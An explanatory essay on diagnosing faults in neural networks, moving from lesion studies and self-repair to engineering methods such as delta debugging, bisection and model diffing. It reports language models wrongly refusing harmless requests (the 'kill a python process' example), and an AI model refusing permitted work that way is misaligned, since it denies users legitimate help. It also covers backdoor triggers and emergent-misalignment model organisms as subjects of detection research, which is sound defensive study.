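Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced a double dissociation between reading concrete words and reading abstract words in an artificial network that had no separate component for either task. Neuropsychologists had already described two patients with opposite patterns of impairment on these tasks. CAV read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones.

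Plaut and Shallice had trained the network on 40 words. It had 32 units for a word's letters, 98 for features of its meaning and 61 for its sounds, with small intermediate layers between them. Letters activated a rough version of the meaning. A loop of "clean-up" units then pulled this towards the exact meaning of one of the 40 words, and that meaning activated the pronunciation.

In Plaut and Shallice's network, cutting connections between the letters and the first intermediate layer mainly damaged the reading of abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly damaged the reading of concrete words. Every word used both sets of connections, so it would have been wrong to infer, by the usual reasoning, that the network had a separate module for each kind of word. Plaut and Shallice had given concrete words more features of meaning than abstract words. As a result, concrete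 words made more use of the clean-up units, and abstract words depended more on the direct connections from the letters.

Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the argument is largely about whether to call the two sites modules, and would prefer to drop the word. He also warns that in a small network, with only ten units in a layer, a single unit can matter so much that it behaves like a module. When he and Nick Chater enlarged their own networks, most apparent double dissociations turned into single ones, in which damage impaired irregular items more than regular ones. A network could need tens or hundreds of times as many intermediate units as the task required to avoid the problem. Even so, Bullinaria found that a large network could produce a genuine double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones.

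Malharin and colleagues repeated the test with 80 words and a simpler network, in which letters connected directly to meanings. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and randomly cut between 10% and 80% of the connections in every copy, which gave them a hundred simulated patients. When the cuts fell between letters and meanings, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the same set of connections had therefore produced opposite deficits in different patients. Cuts among the meaning units harmed performance only on concrete words.

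A neuropsychologist who saw two patients with opposite deficits might conclude that they had lost different modules. Juola and Plunkett (2000) argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that apparent double dissociations can be the two tails of a bell curve, produced by ordinary variation in a network with a single mechanism. Plaut raised the same concern about studies of single patients. Researchers can address this by looking at the whole distribution of deficits, which is easy when they can damage a hundred copies of a network.

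### Three games and 3,510 transistors

Neuroscientists have no design of the brain to check their theories against, but engineers do have the design of a computer chip. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscientists' methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They used an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors and treated three early video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each game.

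Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the other 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these stopped only Donkey Kong when disabled, so a researcher who interpreted the results like those of a brain lesion study might call them "Donkey Kong transistors".

Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors form simple parts such as adders, which do one small step of arithmetic, and nothing on the chip is specialised for a particular game. They doubt that the pattern would carry over to other games. They think lesions might have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, because a failure could then have been traced to that operation. Games involve many operations at once, as do most tasks people give language models. If an engineer ablates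 one attention head and the railway's model can no longer answer questions about Sundays, she shouldn't conclude that the head is specialised for Sundays.

Someone repairing the chip could still use these results as a table for looking up symptoms, much as engineers do with other machines. If a single transistor has failed and the chip starts Space Invaders and Pitfall but not Donkey Kong, the dead transistor must be one of those that stop only Donkey Kong. She doesn't need to know what that transistor normally does. But if no game starts, she has 1,560 candidates, and another 1,565 faults would cause no symptoms. The table narrows the search usefully for only 385 transistors, or 11% of the chip. To narrow it further, she would need more varied tests, which need not rely on a theory of how the chip works.

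A 2002 essay by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik inspired the study. Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio, and he treated the ability to repair something as a sign of understanding it. But with a good enough table matching symptoms to faulty transistors, a technician could replace the right one without knowing what an adder is.

### Lesions in language models

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) lesioned five language models with about a billion weights each. Each layer of these models has attention heads and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The researchers zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer, and repeated this for different components and layers. They then prompted the damaged models to do tasks such as describing a scene or repeating a phrase, and used another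 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check 112,426 of the outputs for symptoms of aphasia.

Attention and feed-forward lesions caused symptoms about equally often, in 56.8% and 59.4% of answers, but differed more in the kind of symptoms they caused. Feed-forward damage led to vague or formulaic answers that wandered off the subject, while attention damage did relatively more harm to fluency and the sounds of words. Problems with grammar and meaning came mostly from damage to early layers, and problems with fluency mostly from damage to layers about 60% of the way through the model. Lesions beyond about 70% of the way through had almost no effect.

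Roll and colleagues found the same broad pattern in all three model families they tested, so a rough map of this kind may apply to more than one model. However, it would be hard to use the map to identify the damaged part of a faulty model. The attention and feed-forward symptom profiles differed overall by only 3.7 percentage points, or 8.1 when the researchers zeroed the whole component. A difference that small is detectable across thousands of answers from many lesioned models, but it offers little help in diagnosing a single model.

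Some researchers have found closer parallels with human patients. In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) lesioned a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Disabling experts that specialised in syntax made the model's output resemble the speech of people with Broca's aphasia, and disabling experts in meaning made it resemble that of people with Wernicke's. In a follow-up, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared targeted lesions with random ones of the same size. The targeted lesions produced aphasia-like deficits more consistently, both in mixture-of-experts models and in ordinary ones, so the effects depended on which parts were disabled as well as on how much of the model was.

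Roll and colleagues also compared the models' answers with 6,000 samples of human language, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia. They found that some lesions resembled certain types of aphasia more than others, but the overall differences were large.

| Symptom | Human samples | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
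| Getting stuck in repetition | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Wandering off the subject | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Some of the repetition comes from the researchers always taking the most probable next token when they generated the answers. But the symptoms also combined differently in the models than in people. In a smaller set labelled by human experts, 50 of 306 human samples fitted the template for a classical type of aphasia, while none of the 255 model samples did. A developer therefore can't use the links neurologists have found between symptoms and brain regions to locate damage in a model. A model whose answers look like Broca's aphasia may have no damage to anything that corresponds to Broca's area.

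Removing a symptom also doesn't necessarily restore the healthy model. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to undo lesions by removing a direction from a model's activations or pushing the activations along one. An attempt counted as successful if the answer no longer showed the targeted deficit. None of the 1,782 attempts using a lesion's own direction, or the 5,346 using random directions, reproduced the intact model's answer. Matching the exact text is a demanding standard, but the answers were often poor even by looser standards, and when removing the lesion's direction succeeded, it was usually because it broke the answer.

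In one case the researchers disabled 276 attention heads in a version of Llama 2, and the model then told the story of Cinderella in a way that resembled Wernicke's aphasia. After the treatment its story was still aphasic, but a classifier assigned it to a different type of aphasia. A tester looking only for signs of Wernicke's aphasia would have recorded a cure. The standard tests for emergent misalignment were misleading in the same way when Dubiński and colleagues tried to remove the misalignment through training.

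### When the rest of the network compensates

In a larger model, with seven billion weights, Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after ablating a single layer. The difference between attention and feed-forward lesions reappeared only when they damaged several layers at once. Other parts of the network may have made up for the loss of a single layer, but the researchers did not test this.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer while a model was recalling a fact and found that another layer compensated. Researchers now usually call this behaviour self-repair. Some networks learn to cope with missing parts because their developers randomly switch parts off during training, a technique called dropout, but the models in this study showed self-repair even though they were trained without it.

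*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how much the rest of a model compensates when researchers ablate a single attention head. Each head contributes directly to the score the model gives each possible next token. If a head adds 2 points to the right token's score, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.5. In tests on a million tokens with Pythia-1B, a model built for research, many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, though it was rarely complete. Even heads in the last layer showed it, so later layers can't be responsible for all of the compensation.

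This differs from a stroke patient's recovery over months. The network's weights don't change between the ablation and the test, so it can't have learned anything in that time. The remaining parts respond to different activations using abilities they already had. In Fischer-Baum and Campana's terms, this is closer to falling back on an existing pathway than to building a new one. Wang, Sun and colleagues retrained the undamaged experts, which is more like rehabilitation.

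Self-repair means that an investigator can't rule out a part just because ablating it changes nothing. The part may normally produce the behaviour, with another taking over when it is ablated. She could ablate two parts at a time, but a model with a thousand heads has 499,500 pairs, and a third head might still compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as unsolved and as one case of a more general difficulty. When several pathways can each produce a behaviour, researchers can arrive at incompatible explanations that fit their experiments equally well.

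### The dead salmon

The title of that paper refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. A scanner measures activity at thousands of points, and if researchers test each point separately, some will appear to respond by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand tests of an inactive brain would give about fifty false findings. The neuroscientists had deliberately not corrected for this.

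Méloux and colleagues ran a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model. They gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and recorded its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in the activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive or negative, and a probe predicted this better than chance. This is possible because even random weights turn different words into different numbers, and a probe can use those differences. Other researchers have extracted plausible explanations from untrained networks using sparse autoencoders and causal methods.

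The simplest control is to apply the same method to a trained network and a randomised copy, and to trust only findings that are stronger in the trained one. When Méloux and colleagues did this for probes, some findings disappeared and others became much weaker. They consider this control a very low bar. A lesion study also needs random lesions of the same size, like those Wang, Zheng and colleagues used, to show that the effect depends on which parts were lesioned.

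Comparison with healthy models is more useful for diagnosis. If a method flags thirty out of a hundred clean models as backdoored, a positive result on a suspect model is weak evidence of a backdoor. An investigator can measure that false positive rate without knowing how any of the models work.

Méloux and colleagues point out that the effect of a particular ablation on a model's output is a definite, measurable quantity. But redundant pathways can make it impossible to tell whether the mechanism resides in the ablated part. An engineer can therefore record that ablating a certain head lowers the model's score on Sunday questions by twenty points, and leave open what the head is for.

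### A patient that researchers can copy

A neurologist has to work with an injury caused by accident or illness, in a patient she has probably never examined before. A developer can copy a model, disable any part of it, ask it the same questions and restore it exactly. Roll and colleagues scored outputs from 2,528 different lesions. Experiments on that scale let researchers match the severity of lesions, include random controls and avoid drawing conclusions from a few unusual cases.

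AI developers can build a table that matches lesions to the symptoms they cause, like one that would help someone repair a video-game chip. If an error in copying or compressing a model had wiped out some of its weights, a developer could make similar lesions in a healthy copy and look for the same symptoms. This would require a good set of tests, but no explanation of how the healthy model works.

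The railway's model gives out-of-date train times because fine-tuning taught it last year's timetable, and deleting parts of a healthy copy is very unlikely to reproduce that fault. To build a table of faults like this, the developer would have to train them into copies of the model, as researchers do with model organisms.

She can still ablate parts of the faulty model itself. If disabling one group of weights stops it from giving the wrong Sunday times, the fault may depend on that group, or she may have removed all of the model's information about Sundays. To find out, she can disable the same group in last month's version. If that version also stops answering questions about Sundays, the ablation wasn't specific to the fault. She can also copy the healthy version's weights for that group into the faulty model and see whether it gives the right times again, which neurologists can't do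 with brains.

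## How engineers find faults, with and without a model of normal operation

A technician who looks up a symptom in a table of past failures is diagnosing from experience. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, contrasts this with diagnosis from a design, in which an engineer has only a description of how the system should work and observations of what it did.

Many software engineers use another approach, which doesn't require a record of past failures or a description of the design. They compare cases where a program works with cases where it fails, and look for differences. The developer of a faulty AI model can't say what each part should do, but she can produce thousands of working and failing cases.

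### Diagnosis from a design

Reiter starts with a list of components, a description of how they behave when they work, and a set of observations. If the observations contradict the assumption that every component works as described, at least one component is broken. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would remove the contradiction, where "minimal" means that every component in the set is necessary. Two components can form a diagnosis together if neither one's failure would remove the contradiction alone.

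In symbols, SD is the system description, OBS is the observations, and AB(c) means that component c is abnormal. A set Δ is a diagnosis if the following statements are consistent with each other, and this isn't true of any smaller set contained in Δ:

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c in Δ} ∪ {not AB(c) : c not in Δ}

The standard example is a circuit of three multipliers and two adders, which *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) works through in detail. The circuit's inputs are A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3.

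| Component | What it should do | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier M1 | X = A × C | 6 |
| Multiplier M2 | Y = B × D | 6 |
| Multiplier M3 | Z = C × E | 6 |
| Adder A1 | F = X + Y | 12 |
| Adder A2 | G = Y + Z | 12 |

A technician measures the two outputs and finds that F is 10 and G is 12. If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, F would be 12, so at least one of them must be faulty. De Kleer and Williams call such a set of components a conflict.

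There is a second conflict, even though G has the right value. Suppose M1 and A1 work. Then X is 6, and since F is 10, Y must be 4. If M3 works too, Z is 6, and a working A2 would add 4 and 6 to make 10. But G is 12, so at least one of M1, M3, A1 and A2 must be faulty.

A diagnosis must include at least one component from each conflict. A1 and M1 appear in both, so either is enough alone. M2 appears only in the first conflict, so a minimal diagnosis that includes M2 must also include either M3 or A2 from the second. There are 32 possible combinations of working and broken components, but only four minimal diagnoses.

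| Diagnosis | X | Y | Z | How it explains the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | A1 adds 6 and 6 and gets 10 |
| M1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | M1's result is 2 too low |
| M2 and M3 | 6 | 4 | 8 | The two errors cancel in G |
| M2 and A2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | A2 adds 4 and 6 and gets 12 |

The technician can work from a description of correct behaviour without knowing how multipliers usually break, because any departure from that description counts as a fault.

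### Choosing the next measurement

To decide between the diagnoses, the technician has to measure something inside the circuit. De Kleer and Williams choose the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty, which they calculate as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that diagnosis i is correct. Entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For each possible measurement, the program calculates the average entropy that would remain afterwards.

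In their example, each component has a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others. Single faults are therefore much more likely than double ones, and after the first two measurements A1 and M1 each have a 47.8% probability of being the only faulty component. Measuring X will probably show which one is faulty, because X should be 6 if it is A1 and 4 if it is M1. Y and Z should be 6 in both cases, so measuring either would provide little information.

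X is 6, which raises the probability that A1 is faulty to 94%. De Kleer and Williams suggest that a technician might stop at around 90%, or at a higher probability if a mistake would be serious. Stopping here would be wrong, because M2's result is 2 too low and A2's is 2 too high. The technician measures Y next and gets 4, so M2 must be faulty. She then finds that Z is 6, which raises the probability that M2 and A2 are both faulty to 97%, so A1 is probably working.

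### What a network's description would have to contain

Anyone with a model's weights can describe its arithmetic completely. Each unit multiplies its inputs by certain weights, adds the results and applies a simple function. The railway's model fits this description exactly even when it gives last year's train times. In Reiter's theory, if the observations are consistent with every component working, the only diagnosis is the empty set of faulty components. An engineer who relied on the arithmetic might therefore detect a defective chip, but she would conclude that a badly fine-tuned model had nothing wrong with it.

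To find the fault from a design, she would need to know what each part of the network should contribute to an answer about Sunday trains. That would require something close to full understanding, at least of the parts involved, so diagnosing a network this way can't provide safety results before full understanding.

Even a good description might not narrow the search much. De Kleer and Williams keep the number of possibilities manageable because circuit designers limit how components interact. In their example, F depends on only three of the five components. In a large language model, almost every part can affect every answer, so one wrong answer might produce a conflict that includes nearly the whole network, and each part in that conflict would be a diagnosis on its own.

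De Kleer and Williams also assume that components fail independently and that measuring a circuit doesn't disturb it. Fine-tuning violates the independence assumption because it adjusts many weights together. Measurement is easier in a network than in a circuit because a developer can record every activation without changing any of them. However, she doesn't know what the activations should be.

The method suits the software around a model better than the model itself, because the software's parts have specifications. For instance, Claude Code was supposed to keep the model's earlier reasoning from one turn to the next, and an engineer could check whether it did.

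### Comparing passing and failing runs

Spectrum-based fault localisation looks for parts of a program that are active when it fails and inactive when it works. A spectrum is a record of which parts ran during a test. *On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund, 2007) illustrates the method with a short program that sorts fractions. The program should swap two fractions when they are in the wrong order, but a mistake in block 4 makes it swap only the numerators.

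In the table, 1 means that a block ran and 0 means that it didn't.

| Input | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| 2/1, 1/1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| 4/1, 2/2, 0/1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| 3/1, 2/2, 4/3, 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Fail |
| 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 1/1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Pass |
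| **Ochiai score** | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 | |

The Ochiai formula, which comes from biology, gives each block a score for suspicion:

score = (failing runs in which the block ran) ÷ √[(all failing runs) × (all runs in which the block ran)]

Block 4 ran in three tests, including the only one that failed, so its score is 1 ÷ √(1 × 3), or 0.58. This is the highest score, and it correctly identifies the faulty block without using any information about what the blocks do.

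The fourth input shows that the method depends on the quality of the test. The program made errors while sorting that list, but they cancelled out and the final answer was correct. If a stricter test had recorded this run as a failure, block 4's score would have risen to 0.82, compared with 0.71 for blocks 3 and 5.

Abreu and colleagues tried the method on 120 faulty versions of seven small programs, using a correct version of each as the healthy reference. The Ochiai formula did better than the others and needed only about six failing runs to perform at its best. But an engineer would still have had to inspect about 20% of a program on average. Abreu and colleagues attribute this limit to the method not using a model of the system.

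Neural networks pose a more basic difficulty because an ordinary network uses nearly all its weights on every input. Almost every part of it would resemble block 1, which runs every time, so knowing that a part ran during a failure doesn't help locate the fault. Shared patterns of activity also matter in conventional software. In tests described in *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026), the best predictor of whether engineers could locate a bug was how many statements had the same pattern as the faulty one.

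Researchers can partly avoid ties by recording how active each neuron is instead of whether it is active. *H-Neurons* (2025) compares activations during correct answers with those during hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. It then uses a classifier to pick out a small set of neurons that best predict a hallucination.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The method selected 22 neurons across three settings, and the activity of 19 of them correlated strongly with that of other neurons. The selection was also only moderately stable when the researchers resampled the data. The classifier may therefore have been choosing among near-duplicates, much as the Ochiai formula would have to choose between blocks 3 and 5.

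The approach is easier to apply to a team of AI agents, because an agent's actions are separate steps that happen in some runs and not in others. In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly rerun a task that a team has failed. A language model converts the logs into lists of actions, and a formula scores each action by how often it occurs in the other runs and by how the agents behave.

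One team had to find the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon, and failed because of a badly worded web search early on. A language model that only read the log attributed the failure to a later step, where the words "file not found" appeared. In the repeated runs, failed runs often included the bad search, while successful runs usually used a better one.

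On 184 failures, the method identified the responsible action 29% of the time. This is far from reliable, but the logs are long and the method doesn't require knowing how any of the agents works. It also identifies only the action, so an engineer who learns that an agent wrote a poor search query still doesn't know what in the model made it do so.

### Bisection

When a program used to work and now doesn't, engineers often search its history. They test the version halfway between the last one known to work and the first one known to fail. If that version works, the fault came later; otherwise, it was already there. *BISCEPTER* (2026) describes this method, called bisection, as common practice in software development. Each test halves the range, so finding the first bad version among n candidates takes about log₂ n tests.

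AI developers can do the same with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that they save during training. With 1,000 checkpoints, ten tests would be enough to find the first faulty one, and the developer wouldn't need to understand how any of the checkpoints work. She could then examine the data used in training just before that checkpoint.

Bisection relies on each test giving the right verdict. *Time Travel* (2025), in which language models judge successive versions of a program's code, points out that one mistake in a five-step search invalidates the whole search. If each verdict is independent and 95% reliable, the chance that all ten verdicts in a ten-step search are right is only 60%. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the developer should ask each checkpoint many questions before deciding whether it passes.

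She also has to assume that the fault appears at some point and then stays. In conventional software a single edit can break a feature, but a model may develop a bad habit gradually over thousands of training steps. Bisection will still return a checkpoint, but it may only be where the habit crossed her threshold for failure. The training data just before that checkpoint may be no worse than the data from a week earlier.

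Bisection can also miss a cause when two causes interact. Suppose the railway adds eight files to its training folder, one at a time, and retrains after each. File 3 is last year's timetable. It does no harm at first, because the model has also learned this year's. File 6 then trains the model to favor the older document when two disagree. Bisection correctly finds that the trouble began with file 6, but it doesn't show that file 3 was also necessary.

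If all eight files arrived together, there would be no history to search. The developer could train one model on files 1 to 4 and another on files 5 to 8, but both would give the right times, so simple halving would leave her with no failing half to divide further.

### Delta debugging

Andreas Zeller designed a method for cases like this after an update to GDB, a widely used debugging tool, stopped it from working with his graphical interface. The update had changed 178,000 lines. His method, delta debugging, treats the difference between the old and new versions as a set of separate changes and searches for a minimal subset that causes the failure (Zeller, 1999, *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*).

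Like bisection, Zeller's method divides the changes into halves and continues with whichever half fails. If both halves pass, it searches each half in turn while keeping all of the other half in place. On the railway's eight files, it would work as follows.

| Test | Files used in training | Train times | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Right | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Right | The cause involves both halves |
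| 3 | 1, 2 and 5, 6, 7, 8 | Right | |
| 4 | 3, 4 and 5, 6, 7, 8 | Wrong | File 3 or 4 is necessary |
| 5 | 3 and 5, 6, 7, 8 | Wrong | File 3 is necessary |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, 6 | Wrong | File 5 or 6 is necessary |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Right | File 6 is necessary |

When a single change is the cause, the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of changes, as in bisection. In the worst case, when every change is necessary, the basic method needs slightly less than two tests per change.

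Zeller's program divided the GDB update into 8,721 changes. Testing them individually would have taken 37 days. Delta debugging took 470 tests over 48 hours, or 289 tests over 20 hours when the program grouped related changes. The cause was a one-line change from "Set arguments" to "Set argument list" in a message, which Zeller's interface could then no longer read. GDB was working properly, and the new wording was better English. Delta debugging had found the change that caused the failure, but Zeller still had to decide which program to fix.

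The basic method relies on three assumptions. Once a set of changes causes a failure, adding more changes must not make the program pass again. The failure must have only one independent cause. Every combination of changes must also give a clear result, but with GDB many combinations did not produce a working program. Zeller's extended method handles unclear results by trying smaller groups of changes, but needs more tests.

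### Searching a prompt

Delta debugging can also shrink an input that causes a failure. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes a version that removes pieces of the input until removing any single remaining piece would make the failure disappear. A draft of the paper, Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, reports that the method reduced an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser to one line in 57 tests. For an input with n pieces, the method needs at most 2 log₂ n tests in the best case and n² + 3n in the worst. For a 100-word prompt, those limits are 13 and 10,300 tests.

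*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this version to language models that refuse harmless requests. One example is the question "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", which is about stopping a computer program. Delta debugging isolates the word "kill", and the model answers when the researchers replace it with "terminate".

Across six models, rewriting the phrases that triggered wrongful refusals reduced those refusals by an average of 69%. The method is entirely black-box. It finds and rewrites the trigger in the prompt but doesn't locate or repair the fault in the model, so the next user who asks how to kill a process may still get a refusal.

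The same search could isolate a backdoor's trigger, but only if the investigator already had a prompt that activated the backdoor, because the search works by shrinking a failing prompt.

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may fail once and pass the next time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) points out that classical delta debugging assumes tests always give the same result, and develops versions for systems where results vary. A developer who controls the model can make it always choose the most probable token, but may then miss failures that occur only occasionally.

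### Searching the training data or the weights

When the fault comes from training data, each test requires another fine-tune. If the railway's folder held 64 files and only one was harmful, repeatedly halving the set would find it in six fine-tunes. That is practical for a small model, but much less so for faults that arose during the original training of a large one. Companies have sometimes divided user traffic or training signals in a similar way when investigating real faults.

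Training data can also violate Zeller's assumptions. Adding files can hide a failure, as Dubiński and colleagues found when they added harmless conversations. If a model trained on a large set of files passes the test, a developer may therefore wrongly conclude that none of those files causes the failure.

The quantity of data may sometimes matter more than any particular example. Zeller's draft describes a program called FLEX that crashed when it received 2,121 or more characters in a row, almost regardless of what they were. Delta debugging needed more than 10,000 tests to reduce the input to exactly 2,121 characters. If a model becomes misaligned only after training on several thousand examples of insecure code, delta debugging might likewise return a few thousand of them. The developer would do better to look at what the examples have in common.

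She could avoid retraining by searching the weights instead. If she has last month's healthy version, she can treat the difference in each layer as one change, apply different combinations of changes and test the resulting models. This extends the practice of copying one group of healthy weights into a faulty model and requires no theory of what the layers do. But a mixture of two versions may produce nonsense, which is neither a pass nor a failure. The layers also adjusted to one another during fine-tuning, so interacting causes are probably common. Self-repair may confuse the results further. If she finds a minimal set of layers whose changes are sufficient to reproduce the fault, she would still have to check that restoring those layers in the faulty model removes it.

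## Reading a corrupted fine-tune by comparing it with the original

Delta debugging can find the change that causes a fault, but only if the developer already has a test that the faulty model fails. Often she has only the models from before and after a fine-tune, and a suspicion that the model learned something it shouldn't have. Model diffing suits this situation better because it is meant to describe whatever changed between the two versions.

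According to *Model Diffing*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, the phrase "model diffing" comes from a post about the views of Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and one of Anthropic's founders. Anthropic's interpretability team later popularised it by comparing the method to how engineers review software. When a programmer updates a large program, her colleagues read a "diff", a list of the lines she added, removed or altered, instead of rereading the whole program. The team hoped people could review a model's safety the same way, by concentrating on how it differs from a version already in use.

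The difference between the original and the fine-tuned model should be simpler than either model as a whole. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computing power of the original training, and Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) suppose in *Diff Mining* that fine-tuning mostly changes which existing abilities the model emphasizes. Much of what makes a network hard to read, such as its handling of grammar and geography, should be nearly the same in both versions and cancel out when they are compared.

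A code reviewer can read the changed lines of a program because she knows the programming language. Fine-tuning, however, may change billions of weights by tiny amounts, and a list of those changes is as unreadable as the weights themselves. Every method of model diffing therefore has to translate the difference into something a person can read. Several use the network itself to do this, which works even if nobody can explain how the network does it.

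### The Activation Difference Lens

One of the simplest methods is the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. ADL doesn't require the fine-tuning data or any idea of what it might contain.

The researchers run both versions of the model on 10,000 ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tune. For each of the first five tokens, they take the activations in the middle layer of the fine-tuned model and subtract those of the original. They then average the result over all the texts, separately for each position:

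δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ [h_ft(xᵢ, j) − h_base(xᵢ, j)]

Here N is the number of texts, xᵢ is one of them, j is the token position, and h_ft and h_base are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models. Both models read the same text, so the subtraction cancels their shared response to it. Averaging then removes most of the differences that depend on the text, leaving mainly what the fine-tuned model adds regardless of its input.

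Next, the researchers turn δ̄ into words. They could apply the network's final step, which converts activations into a score for every token, directly to δ̄, but a technique called Patchscope gave better results. They write a prompt containing a few unrelated words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, so that the natural continuation is to repeat whatever comes next. They then insert a scaled copy of δ̄ at the end of the prompt and see which tokens the model predicts. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top twenty tokens at the most informative position were relevant to the fine-tuning data.

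They also steer the fine-tuned model with the difference, adding a multiple of δ̄ to its activations at every token while it answers twenty everyday requests. They use the largest multiple that leaves the text coherent. When they ask the steered finance model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promotes high-growth stocks.

Finally, an investigating agent (GPT-5 in most tests) receives the tokens and the steered and unsteered answers. The agent proposes what the fine-tune was for and can check its idea by sending a few prompts to both models. Another language model, which has the correct answer, grades the agent's description from 1 to 5.

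Minder and colleagues tested this on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as wrong rules for baking cakes. Six had been trained on harmful advice and showed emergent misalignment. Another six played a guessing game in which they had to hint at a secret word, and the last had learned to prefer cats from training on lists of numbers. For comparison, some agents received only ordinary answers and had to rely on prompting.

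| What the agent received | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more (broad subject) | Grade of 4 or more (specific details) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With ADL, the agent identified the broad subject more than twice as often as the best agent without it, while sending a tenth as many prompts. It was thirty times as likely to find the details, mainly because agents without ADL almost never found them. An agent could also earn a grade of 2 without identifying the fault, for example by reporting that a model's training was about baking without noticing that the baking advice was wrong. From the ADL results alone, the agent reliably recognised harmful training data or abnormal behaviour in only three of the six misaligned models.

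### Whether the traces are only overfitting

A model fine-tuned on cake recipes is biased towards cakes even when it processes the first words of an unrelated web page. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the model has fitted its training examples in a way that doesn't suit other text. When every example is about the same subject, a model can reduce its error by always favouring that subject.

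To test this, they removed the lean while the fine-tuned model was running. At each token they replaced the part of its activation that lay along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the original model:

h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ ÷ ‖δ̄‖²

P keeps the part of an activation along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. If the lean is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and better at predicting ordinary text. All three models tested did get worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. The Qwen and Llama models got better at predicting ordinary text, but Gemma did not, and replacing its activations along any direction tended to do harm.

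They then mixed ordinary text into the 40,000 examples used to fine-tune models on false facts. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts substantially weakened the traces. With 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In one small Llama model, the traces fell to the level of a healthy model at the first step, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Learning declined much less in the other two models.

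These results support a serious objection to ADL, that it works on model organisms because researchers build them with unusually uniform data. A fault that arose in ordinary training might leave no such trace. Minder and colleagues also examined the broad fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and found little or no readable trace. Models adapted to a whole professional field had traces that were fainter than those in model organisms but still partly readable.

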